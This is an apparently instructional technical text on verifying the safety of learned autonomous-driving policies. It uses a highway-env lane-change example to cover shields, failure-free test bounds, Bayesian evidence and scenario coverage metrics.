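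Their program starts with a known traffic situation and a maximum error, such as a change of 1/255 in the brightness of each pixel. It calculates which actions the policy could choose under any error up to that size. If there are several, it simulates each one and repeats the calculation at the next step, which produces a tree of possible futures. If the car never collides or comes within one unit of another car in any branch, the program certifies that error size and tries a larger one.

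Such a certificate covers an infinite number of distorted images, which testing cannot do. Trying to certify a policy can also reveal a weakness that ordinary scores do not show. The policies with standard training earned high rewards, but the program could not certify them for any meaningful error size. Training against distorted images improved the certification results considerably.

The certificate still applies only to one starting situation and to 5, 10 or 15 steps. In the highway scenario, the other cars drive at constant speed and the policy always receives its exact position. The program also treats the simulator as correct. Even the longest certificate would cover fewer than half of the 40 decisions in one of the developer's 1,000 episodes. A limit on changes in pixel brightness does not cover every kind of perception error. For example, glare that completely hides a car changes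 many pixels by far more than 1/255.

### The case for proofs, and the reply

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough evidence for very low accident rates, and that each software change would require a new round of driving. A shield largely avoids the need for repeated driving because its proof does not depend on how the policy works. For example, Krasowski and colleagues found that policies trained without the shield caused no collisions once it was added.

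Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object to relying on simulators. Even if engineers have confirmed that a simulator correctly predicts one policy's accident rate, a new policy might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model that confusion. A proof based on physical limits handles this better because it requires knowing only how hard a driver can brake, not why the driver brakes.

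The assumed limits can be wrong. Koopman and colleagues list events that would break the assumptions behind the following distance. A boulder can stop the front car faster than any brakes, and the car can slide backwards on an icy hill. Cargo, such as a load of slime eels, can spill onto the road, and the rear car's brakes can overheat. Wider limits would cover more of these events, but they could require the car to stay 727 metres behind the car ahead on a dry summer day, and few people would buy a car that did that.

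The rule can be wrong too, or at least weaker than it sounds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car surrounded by traffic cannot rule out a collision, so they aim for a car that never causes one. This is a reasonable goal, but a car that never causes an accident can still be in one. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that checking a step does not supply a legitimate specification or show that its assumptions about the environment are true.

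Guarantees vary even among methods with a shield. Wang and Althoff compare 29 earlier methods for safe learning in automated driving. By their account, four guarantee safety without a time limit and 14 have no safety guarantee. The other 11 guarantee safety only under a restriction, such as a single time step, a fixed planning period, or an accurate model.

A formal safety proof is useful because it replaces a vague worry about everything that might happen with a list of specific conditions, each of which engineers can investigate. The strength of the safety claim then depends on how well they investigate those conditions.

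### Listing and monitoring the assumptions

To make the list, go through the proof and write down every number and every "never". For each entry, ask how the car could notice that the assumption had failed, and whether it would notice in time. For a shield that keeps a safe distance, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Possible check while driving | Response if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
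| The car's own brakes reach the assumed strength | Brake briefly from time to time | Increase the gap |
| The road has enough grip | Temperature, rain sensor, map | Use the limits for ice |
| Other drivers obey the assumed rules | Compare their movements with the rules | Drop the assumption for that driver |
| The car in front brakes no harder than the limit | Measure its braking | Brake fully, though it may be too late |
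| The sensors detect every relevant car | Compare independent sensors | Slow down |
| The shield finishes its calculation in time | Timer | Continue with the last safe plan |

Several of these responses already exist. Wang and Althoff's shield changes its assumptions about another vehicle while it detects a violation. Wang's shield relaxes its constraints after an illegal cut-in, then restores the safe distance as soon as possible. The timer matters because a moving car, unlike a simulation, can't wait for the calculation to finish. Wang and Althoff's shield needed 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans, though they expect faster code to reduce this.

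Koopman and colleagues propose a more systematic approach. They divide the operational design domain into small regions, such as "dry and flat" or "possible ice", and prove a safe distance for each. The car keeps track of which region it is in and switches early when conditions may change, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof within each region stays exact. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region, which still needs statistical evidence.

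*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a system cannot directly monitor every verified property while it runs. A related problem affects the braking limit in the table, because the car behind can detect that the limit was wrong only when the car in front is already braking too hard. Readers should also check what a monitor's own guarantee covers. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a learned safety certificate during operation and has a statistical guarantee about false alarms. A low rate of false alarms does not mean that the monitor catches every real failure.

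The developer could add a shield to the lane-change policy and prove the shield correct for highway-env. The shield would need information about cars behind, which the policy's default observation mostly leaves out. It would also need a limit on how hard other cars can brake, and the obvious choice is the simulator's own cap of 6 m/s² for the surrounding cars. Suppose the tested car can brake equally hard and reacts within one second, the time between two decisions. With both cars at 25 m/s and no acceleration during the reaction time, the safe gap is 25 metres. If the car in front braked at 11.5 m/s² on a real road, the necessary gap would be about 50 metres. A car that kept the proven 25 metres would hit the car in front at about 62 km/h.

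## Calculating what failure-free runs prove

The developer's 1,000 failure-free episodes are evidence even without a shield or a proof, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is. The calculation applies to any system tested in independent runs, each of which either fails or doesn't.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the policy crashes in one episode. It gets through one episode with probability 1 − p, and through n independent episodes with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record requires a lot of luck. At 95% confidence, we rule out every p that would have needed luck of less than 5%. The largest p that survives is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05:

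p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 episodes this gives 0.299%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The bound is about 3% for 100 clean runs and 0.03% for 10,000.

The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the policy crashes in at most 0.3% of episodes from highway-v0's default generator, or about one in 330. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But a policy that crashes once in every 1,000 episodes would pass this test 37% of the time.

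"95% confidence" means that if p were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that p is below the bound also depends on what we believed before the test, so it need not be 95%.

A single collision would have raised the bound from 0.3% to 0.47%. To keep the bound at 0.3% despite one collision, the developer would have needed to plan a test of about 1,600 episodes from the start.

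### Human drivers and the 275 million miles

At about a kilometre (0.62 miles) per episode, the bound is equivalent to 3 crashes per 1,000 kilometres, or 4.8 per 1,000 miles.

*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives 39,254 deaths and a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. A National Safety Council summary lists the agency's estimate of 6.18 million crashes for the same year. Dividing crashes by miles gives a human crash rate of about 1.9 per million miles, so the developer's bound is about 2,600 times the human rate.

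The comparison is rough. Many minor crashes never reach the police, and by one estimate, including them roughly doubles the human rate. That rate must also be multiplied by 1.8, the average number of vehicles in a crash, because the simulator counts every collision involving the tested car. After both corrections, the bound is still about 700 times the human rate.

The record is too short to rule out that the policy drives 700 times worse than a person, though it is not evidence that the policy is that bad. Some driving software is. *TeraSim* (2025) measured the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic and found 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a system would complete the developer's 621 miles without a crash about one time in 13.

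Bringing the bound down to the human rate of 1.9 per million miles would take 1.6 million clean miles, or about 2.6 million episodes. That is feasible for a light simulator running on many machines. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, and here the numbers become famous. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, turned the same formula around to find the distance required:

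n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive about 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

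A bound means little without its confidence level, because the figure changes with the level chosen. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. The developer's 1,000 episodes would support a bound of 0.07% at 50% confidence and 0.46% at 99%.

The death rate for human drivers has hardly changed since Kalra and Paddock's study. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which by their calculation would require 272 million miles without a death. Driverless fleets, however, have grown a lot. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by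 the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. A large operator can now cover the required distance, but only after releasing its cars onto public roads. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not settle the matter before release, and for deaths that still looks right.

The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected.

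### The types of scenario that never came up

So far, each run has counted as a random draw from the driving that matters. To see what happens when it isn't, divide real use into types of scenario, such as car-following, merging traffic and trucks cutting in. The failure probability per scenario, as Zhao and colleagues write it, is a sum over the types:

failure probability = f₁ × p₁ + f₂ × p₂ + … + f_k × p_k

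Each f is one type's share of real use, and each p is the probability of failure within that type. The shares add up to 1.

Now put the types into two groups, those the tests included and those they left out. Call the share of use in the second group u:

failure probability = (1 − u) × p_tested + u × p_untested

Suppose that u is 2%, and that within the tested types the 1,000 runs matched the frequencies of real use. The clean record then limits p_tested to 0.3% but places no limit on p_untested, which could be as high as 100%. The best available bound is 0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 2.3%, and nearly all of it comes from scenarios the developer never ran.

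More runs of the same kind barely help:

| Share of use never tested | 1,000 clean runs | 10,000 clean runs | 1,000,000 clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.30% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| 2% | 2.29% | 2.03% | 2.00% |
| 10% | 10.27% | 10.03% | 10.00% |

The bound in each row levels off at the untested share. With 2% untested, the bound is 2% whether the system completes a million failure-free episodes or a billion.

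A policy is unlikely to fail in every untested scenario, so it is better to assume a lower failure rate when there is evidence for one. But that rate can still be high for a policy that never failed in testing. In the CARLA tests, action checking alone had no collisions until other cars forced their way in, and then it crashed in 62% of episodes. A similar failure rate in the untested 2% would add 1.2 percentage points to the overall rate, four times the whole bound from the 1,000 runs.

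Testing the missing types works far better than arguing about them. A hundred clean runs drawn from those types limit p_untested to 3%, which cuts their contribution from 2% to 0.06% and brings the overall bound to 0.35%. This result depends on two bounds, each of which could be wrong 5% of the time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for combining them, which is to add the error rates, so the 0.35% holds with at least 90% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, the developer can calculate each bound at 97.5%, which raises the total to 0.43%.

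This assumes that the developer knows u, which takes data about real traffic and a measurement of coverage.

### Repeats, retries and changes

The formula holds only if the runs are independent. If one run's outcome makes the next run's outcome more predictable, the second run adds less information. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which the outcomes are perfectly correlated and a thousand clean runs prove no more than one.

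highway-v0 does well here because every episode starts afresh with a new random arrangement of cars. The developer can still spoil this by accident. Suppose the test script cycles through only 100 random seeds. If the policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, the 1,000 episodes are 100 different episodes played ten times each, and the correct bound is 3%. Road driving is harder, since heavy rain can cause a whole series of mistakes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to intervene during a drive. For its successive decisions, they call the independence assumption "only approximate, at best".

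The bound also has to account for luck when a developer keeps the best of several training seeds. Suppose ten policies each crash in 0.3% of episodes, and the developer tests each one for 1,000 episodes. Each policy has a 5% chance of a clean record, but at least one of the ten will have a clean record 40% of the time, so it would be wrong to report only that policy with a bound of 0.3%. Unless the developer tests the chosen policy on fresh episodes, they have to divide the permitted 5% error among the ten, which raises the bound to 0.53%.

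Retrying has the same effect. A developer who sees a collision in episode 700 might restart the count and stop at the first run of 1,000 collision-free episodes. A policy that crashes in 0.3% of episodes will eventually produce such a run, after about 6,400 episodes on average. Betschinske and colleagues find the zero-failure formula in an annex to ISO 21448, the safety standard for driving functions that can be hazardous without any fault. They point out that extending a failed test inflates the error rate. If the system fails, engineers may have to change it and then start a new test.

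The old runs don't automatically count as evidence about the changed system. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) derives a sample size from the same formula and assumes that the tested policy stays the same throughout. Retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. This makes old road mileage hard to use, but in highway-env the developer can just run another 1,000 episodes.

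Finally, the test may include every type of scenario but in the wrong proportions. Suppose a policy never crashes in light traffic and crashes in 1% of dense-traffic scenarios. If dense traffic makes up 5% of the test, the policy crashes in 0.05% of test episodes and has a 61% chance of finishing the test without a crash. If dense traffic makes up 30% of real use, the policy crashes in 0.3% of real scenarios, six times the rate in the test.

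The formula for the failure probability gives a correction for this. If no type is more than six times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most six times the one in the test, so the bound from 1,000 clean runs rises from 0.3% to 1.8%. This assumes that, within each type, the policy fails as often in use as in the test. No multiple is large enough for a type that the test leaves out, so the untested share needs its own term.

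### Adding engineering evidence

Engineers can reasonably object that all these calculations ignore what they know about a system beyond its test record. A lane-change policy behind a carefully verified shield deserves more trust than an unknown program with the same 1,000 clean runs, but the zero-failure bound is the same for both.

Bayesian inference can include such knowledge. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the test results. A clean record shifts probability toward the values of p that made such a record more likely. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every range of values, and few people could defend all of those choices. When a test produces no failures, choices that look harmless can largely determine the answer.

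*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence can support, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.01%". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim and reports that confidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved that the worst prior puts all its weight on just two values. With no failures, these are the engineering goal ε and a value just above the bound b that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean runs, the confidence in the bound is

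θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

where θ is the prior confidence that the system meets the goal.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem, with the goal that the car be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

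In the running case, where the goal is 0.01% per episode, the formula gives a bound of about 0.08% for a prior confidence of 90%, 0.30% for 50% and 0.52% for 10%. The reply's mathematics is therefore correct, since strong prior evidence can reduce the bound to less than a third of the one from the ordinary calculation, although weak prior evidence makes it looser.

An assessor whose prior only supports a goal of 0.01% cannot justify a claim below 0.01%, no matter how many clean runs there are. Once failures occur, using a prior can also require more miles than the classical calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao, Robu and colleagues found that even the assessor with 90% prior confidence needed 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the classical calculation needed 5 billion.

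A similar calculation can estimate how much evidence from one set of operating conditions counts in another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven without failure in a city's winter and must now drive there in summer. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, which is a useful reduction in summer testing but far less than full credit for the winter runs. The example also assumes that the software is unchanged.

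The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but they say that how to support strong enough priors for automated vehicles is an unsolved problem. They also mention simulation as a possible source, but for the developer that would be circular, because a prior based on earlier highway-env runs has the same gaps as the new runs. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including Bayesian statistics, and found substantial gaps or shortcomings in all of them.

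Salako and Muhammad show that when a log counts a monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor who uses it can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when trying to be cautious.

Prior evidence does not remove the problem of the untested 2% either. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability over all real use is at most 0.01%, and wants to claim that it is below 1%. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the policy is perfect in the tested types and fails in more than half of the untested 2%. Such a policy passes every test, while a good policy has a small chance of failing in the tested types and so is less likely to produce a clean record. The assessor's guaranteed confidence in the claim therefore falls from 90% to 89% after 1,000 clean episodes, and to 76% after 10,000.

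Salako and Zhao found the same pattern when an assessor is not certain that the runs are independent. Confidence in the system first rises with the number of clean runs, then falls. A very long clean record can mean that the system is excellent, or that the tests are too easy or the test equipment is missing failures. More runs of the same test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The assessor needs runs of the scenario types missing from the tests, or engineering evidence that applies directly to those types, such as a proof that the shield keeps its distance when a truck cuts in.

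## Measuring how much of the intended use the scenarios cover

A bound based on clean runs is only as reliable as the estimate of u, the share of real use that the tests left out. To estimate u, a developer needs a list of what real use contains and a record of which items the tests exercised. *Coverage* is the share of listed items that the tests exercised, and it depends heavily on how the developer writes the list.

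### From a list of conditions to a percentage

Suppose the developer intends the lane-change policy for an ODD of divided motorways with two to four lanes in each direction, by day and by night, on dry and wet roads. The developer turns each condition into a parameter, divides the parameter into bins, and decides when a bin counts as exercised. Here we use a lenient rule that requires only one completed episode per bin. For listing the conditions, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) refers to ISO 34503 for describing an ODD and ISO 34504 for the matching labels.

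| Condition | Bins | Exercised in the 1,000 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lanes per direction | 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Road shape | straight, curved | straight |
| Road section | open road, on-ramp, exit | open road |
| Surface | dry, wet | dry |
| Light | day, night | day |
| Traffic density | light, medium, dense | one setting |
| Other vehicles | cars only, cars and trucks | cars only |
| Other drivers | attentive, slow to react, forcing their way in | attentive |

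Counting "dry" and "day" as covered is generous, because highway-env models neither weather nor light. The test exercised 8 of the table's 20 bins, so coverage is 40%. It reaches 40% without varying any condition, because every episode must fall into some bin in every row.

The developer could also count pairs of bins from different rows, such as "wet" with "curved". The same 1,000 episodes exercised 28 of the 174 pairs, or 16%. If the developer counts complete combinations, with one bin from each row, the episodes exercised one of 1,296, or 0.08%.

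### Combinations of parameter values

Counting each parameter separately gives the highest coverage figure. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) ran CARLA's built-in autopilot through 1,024 encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. They divided five parameters into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins. Every bin came up at least once, so they report 100% coverage and "comprehensive exploration of the defined safety-critical parameter space". Nine well-chosen runs could have produced the same figure, because no parameter has more than nine bins.

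The five parameters have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations. If each run tests one combination, 1,024 runs can cover at most 6.8% of them. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they consider critical. They therefore count at most 1,177 combinations as critical, less than 8% of the total, so how much the 87% shows depends on how well they chose the critical combinations.

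Testing every combination of parameter values quickly becomes impractical. Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take nearly 27 years to test at a thousand runs a night. The same parameters have only 1,125 pairs of values, because they form 45 pairs of parameters with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values each. A single run tests 45 of these value pairs, one for each pair of parameters.

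Covering every pair of values for any two parameters takes at least 25 runs, and 45 runs are enough to do this for all ten parameters. One way to build such a set starts by numbering both the values and the first five parameters 0 to 4. There is one run for each of the 25 choices of two numbers a and b from 0 to 4, and in that run parameter k takes the remainder of a + k × b after division by five. Each of the other five parameters copies a different one of the first five. These 25 runs contain every pair of values except the unequal pairs between a parameter and its copy. Twenty more runs add those pairs by giving the first five parameters one value and the last five another, with one run for each ordered pair of different values.

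The weakness of pairwise testing is that some failures need three or more conditions at once, such as a wet road, a truck and a driver who forces a way in:

| Values considered together | Possible combinations | 45 designed runs | 1,000 random runs, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,125 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 15,000 | at most 36% | 99.97% |
| 4 | 131,250 | at most 7% | 80% |
| All 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0005% | 0.01% |

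The designed set is useful when each run is expensive, as on a test track. In a fast simulator, a thousand random runs cover all the pairs anyway, and many larger combinations, as long as the generator varies all ten parameters. The generator in the running case varies none of the eight conditions in the table.

### Scenario types and starting situations

Instead of parameters, a developer can list types of scenario, such as "cut-in" or "the car ahead brakes". De Gelder and colleagues combine such categories with tags, such as "truck" or "faster than the tested car". Every category should occur with every tag at least n times:

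coverage = sum of min(n, scenarios with this category and tag) / (n × number of categories × number of tags)

With two categories, two tags and n = 10, the four counts might be 25, 4, 10 and 0. Each count contributes at most 10, so coverage is (10 + 4 + 10 + 0) / 40 = 60%.

De Gelder and colleagues applied the formula to the highD recordings of German motorways, the source of Krasowski and colleagues' scenarios. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories and used 18 tags. With n = 10, coverage was 100%. But the tags described only the type, position, speed and movement of nearby vehicles, not weather or light, so a database with no rainy days could also have scored 100%.

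They also found that about 75% of the recorded time fell into at least one of the ten categories. In the remaining time, no other vehicle was doing anything on their list. They note that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise this figure to 100% without any new data.

Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, define scenario types as combinations of features. Three yes-or-no features, such as oncoming traffic, a pedestrian crossing and a left turn, give 2³ = 8 possible types, so a database containing only one of them has 12.5% coverage. Each further independent feature doubles the number of types. They recorded 1,104 hours of simulated driving in CARLA and classified the same recordings using different sets of features. Coverage fell from 100% with only road layout and driving manoeuvres to 26% with all the features, which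 left 3,702 types that never occurred.

The 3,702 missing types are too many to read through, and some may be impossible on a real road because the method counts combinations without checking whether they can occur. Schallau and colleagues therefore also list pairs of features that never appeared together. One pair was overtaking and changing lanes, which matters a great deal when testing a lane-change policy.

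Labelling real recordings by hand is slow, so in *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) people label only a small set of driving scenes. A vision-language model learns from these and labels many more, and a small network then learns to predict the labels from data the car's perception software has already computed. The labels cover 95 kinds of conflict, from loss of traction to head-on approaches, taken from a large American study of human driving. Labelling errors matter most for rare kinds. If a conflict occurs in one of 10,000 scenes and the network wrongly reports it in one of 1,000, about ten of every eleven reports are false, and that kind of conflict may look well covered when it is almost absent.

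*Situation coverage* applies to a moment instead of a whole scenario. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) defines a situation as the arrangement before a simulation starts, together with the conditions that influence behaviour at a given time. For a lane change, the developer could record the direction (left or right), the nearest car behind in the new lane (none, slower or faster) and the nearest car ahead in it (none, near or far). That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 situations. If the policy began lane changes in 12 of them, coverage is 67%.

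De Gelder and colleagues summarise two requirements that Alexander and colleagues set for a coverage measure. It should give a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. A count of kilometres or simulated scenarios meets neither requirement, because such a count has no upper limit.

Higher situation coverage does not always mean better tests. Franco-Vivo simulated a car on a 99-metre road with one to five pedestrians, who ranged from random walkers to planners that predicted the car's movement. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. With few pedestrians, the more capable ones produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage, because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting and left them less time to produce new situations.

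### Relations between vehicles and their behaviour

A list of types works poorly for busy traffic, where one car may be following, overtaking and approaching an exit at once. Graph-based coverage represents each vehicle as a point and each relation, such as "follows" or "drives beside", as a line between two points. A program then searches this graph for known patterns. If six of the ten vehicles in a scene belong to at least one pattern, coverage of that scene is 60%.

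In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) defined 18 patterns of road users and searched for them in 17,000 recorded scenes from American cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns accounted for 62% of the road users. The other 38% were in arrangements missing from the list, and such omissions are the main weakness of hand-written patterns.

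Comparing the two datasets is more informative than the 62%. In a "cut-out", the car ahead leaves its lane and exposes whatever is in front of it. Cut-outs at intersections appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, or about six scenes, which would be enough to mark the pattern as exercised. The simulation also had gaps within well-covered patterns. Where one car followed another with a third beside them, it had very few neighbouring cars at 12 to 15 m/s, although those speeds were common in the real data.

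*Behaviour coverage* is the share of possible actions that the vehicles and pedestrians take. The policy in the running case has five possible actions, so if it never moved left and never slowed down, it used three of five, or 60%. The weakness is that a lane change on an empty road counts as much as one into a tight gap.

The developer also has to measure behaviour coverage again after retraining. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others and leaves too little distance. The next version of the software keeps a larger distance, so the car stays in its lane and passes the same test, which no longer contains a lane change.

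### Weighting by how often conditions occur

None of these measures gives u, because they count every item equally, whether it makes up half of all driving or a few seconds a year. Weighted coverage adds up the exercised items' shares of real use, and u is the remaining share.

The share of scenario types tested can differ greatly from the share of driving they cover. In one of Schallau and colleagues' classifications, 175 types occurred, but the 15 most common accounted for 85,120 of the 113,767 recorded segments. A developer who tested only those 15 would cover 9% of the observed types but 75% of the recorded segments.

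These weights are only an illustration because they come from simulated traffic. Real use requires weights from recorded traffic. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method that estimates how many times per hour each scenario occurs, simulates the system's response, and adds up the expected number of undesired events.

In the running case, a single row can be enough to show that coverage is low. Suppose traffic data show that 5% of driving in the ODD is on roads with four lanes in each direction. All 1,000 episodes use such roads, so weighted coverage is at most 5% and u is at least 95%. The clean record therefore provides almost no bound for the ODD as a whole.

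Weighting conditions by frequency can hide the omission of rare but dangerous ones. Wrong-way drivers, for example, make up a tiny share of motorway traffic, so leaving them out barely lowers the score. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) multiplies each condition's frequency by a number for the severity of its consequences, which makes such omissions visible, although someone still has to choose the severity numbers.

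### Requested, realised and valid conditions

A test script can request rain without the simulator producing any. This is a particular problem with *world models*, neural networks that generate traffic and camera images in response to what the tested car does. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tester who requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only vehicles. The paper separately counts the conditions that were requested, those that occurred, and those that occurred in a valid run, meaning one that was plausible and did not duplicate an earlier run. If a tester requests 20 conditions, 16 occur, and 12 of those occur in valid runs, realised coverage is 80% and valid coverage is 60%.

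They tried this on DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images, using two driving systems and six descriptions of weather and traffic. Of 360 requested runs, 304 were complete. The completion rate was 97% for 5-second runs and 72% for 7.5-second runs. In one group of 15 requests, the simulator produced files but the driving system never responded, so a report that counted requests would have wrongly included those 15 as tests of the driving system.

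Validity made an even larger difference in a second experiment. Among 1,219 dangerous-looking events from the traffic simulator TeraSim, 690 were artefacts of the simulation, such as emergency stops where the map had a disconnected road. When Cui and colleagues selected 100 events for the widest coverage, they got 58 artefacts and 17 valid failures. With their own selection rule, they got 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with slightly lower coverage.

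That comparison favours their rule, which penalises events that already have a high artefact score. The labels also depend partly on judgement. In an audit of 141 events, the initial and reviewed labels matched exactly for only 41%. Most of the disagreements were about duplicates, and the review supported the artefact labels. The counts of requested and completed runs do not depend on these judgements, and any developer can record them.

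### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All these measures start from a list, and the list may be incomplete. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much is missing from a sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

unseen share ≈ types seen exactly once / number of observations

This works because each observation can be treated as if it were new and compared with the rest of the record. Its type is missing from the rest only if that type occurred exactly once. The share of such observations therefore estimates how often a new observation will be of an unseen type. If 1,000 recorded traffic scenarios include 20 types that occurred once, an estimated 2% of new scenarios will be of types not in the record.

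The estimate can be rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 to 0.62 divided by the number of observations. In that worst case, the typical error is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 observations, which is larger than the estimate itself, and about 0.25 points with 100,000.

The answer also depends on what counts as a type. If the developer treats each exact starting arrangement in the 1,000 episodes as a type, every type occurs once and the unseen share is 100%. If "straight road with four lanes" is a type, it occurs 1,000 times and the unseen share is zero. Pal and colleagues saw the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by sensor angle and intensity, they got 78 states, and more of the data fell into states with few examples. With an even finer division, about 95% of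 the data was in states with fewer than five examples.

Pal and colleagues note that few people have applied this kind of estimate to the risks of deploying machine-learning systems. Their examples are wearables and hospital admissions, not driving. They also calculate their results from observed frequencies, which give zero weight to any state that never occurred, so the 95% describes rarely seen states and excludes unseen ones.

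In driving research, Hauer and colleagues use a related calculation, the *coupon collector's problem*, to work out how many scenarios a database needs before a type with a given probability would almost certainly have appeared. For a single type, this is the zero-failure formula again. A type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000 observations, and one that makes up one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 for the same chance. If several types are equally rare, collecting all of them takes longer. One of their examples, which contained many types with probabilities between 0.01% and 0.05%, needed about 46,000 observations.

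In another example, they take an invented database of 50,000 motorway scenarios and conclude with 99% confidence that it is missing no type with a probability of one in 10,000 or more. Many rarer types could still be missing and together make up a noticeable share of traffic. Suppose 2,000 types each have a probability of one in 100,000, so together they make up 2% of traffic. After 50,000 observations, about 1,213 of them would still be missing, and these would account for 1.2% of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate would detect this missing share, because about 607 of the types would have appeared exactly once, and 607 / 50,000 is also 1.2%.

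Both methods assume independent observations from the traffic the system is intended for. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. *NOVA* (2026), a study of discovery by AI systems, likewise specifies that the Good–Turing estimate applies to the generator that produced the sample. For highway-v0, it could estimate how many of the generator's arrangements have not yet appeared, but it would not account for trucks, because the generator never produces them. The developer has to apply both methods to recorded motorway traffic and then check whether the simulator can reproduce the types in the recordings.

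### Why 100% coverage does not limit the risk

Even when the list of bins is complete, tests can miss failures inside a bin. For example, one bin covers gaps of 10 to 20 metres to a slower car ahead and closing speeds of 5 to 10 m/s. Suppose the policy takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the car ahead keeps its speed. At a closing speed of v, the policy needs a gap of v + v²/12 metres. At the bin's midpoint, a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 7.5 m/s, it needs 12.2 metres and passes. With a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 9 m/s, it needs 15.8 metres and crashes. If all values in the bin are equally common, the policy crashes in about 28% of cases, but a developer who tests only the midpoint records a pass.

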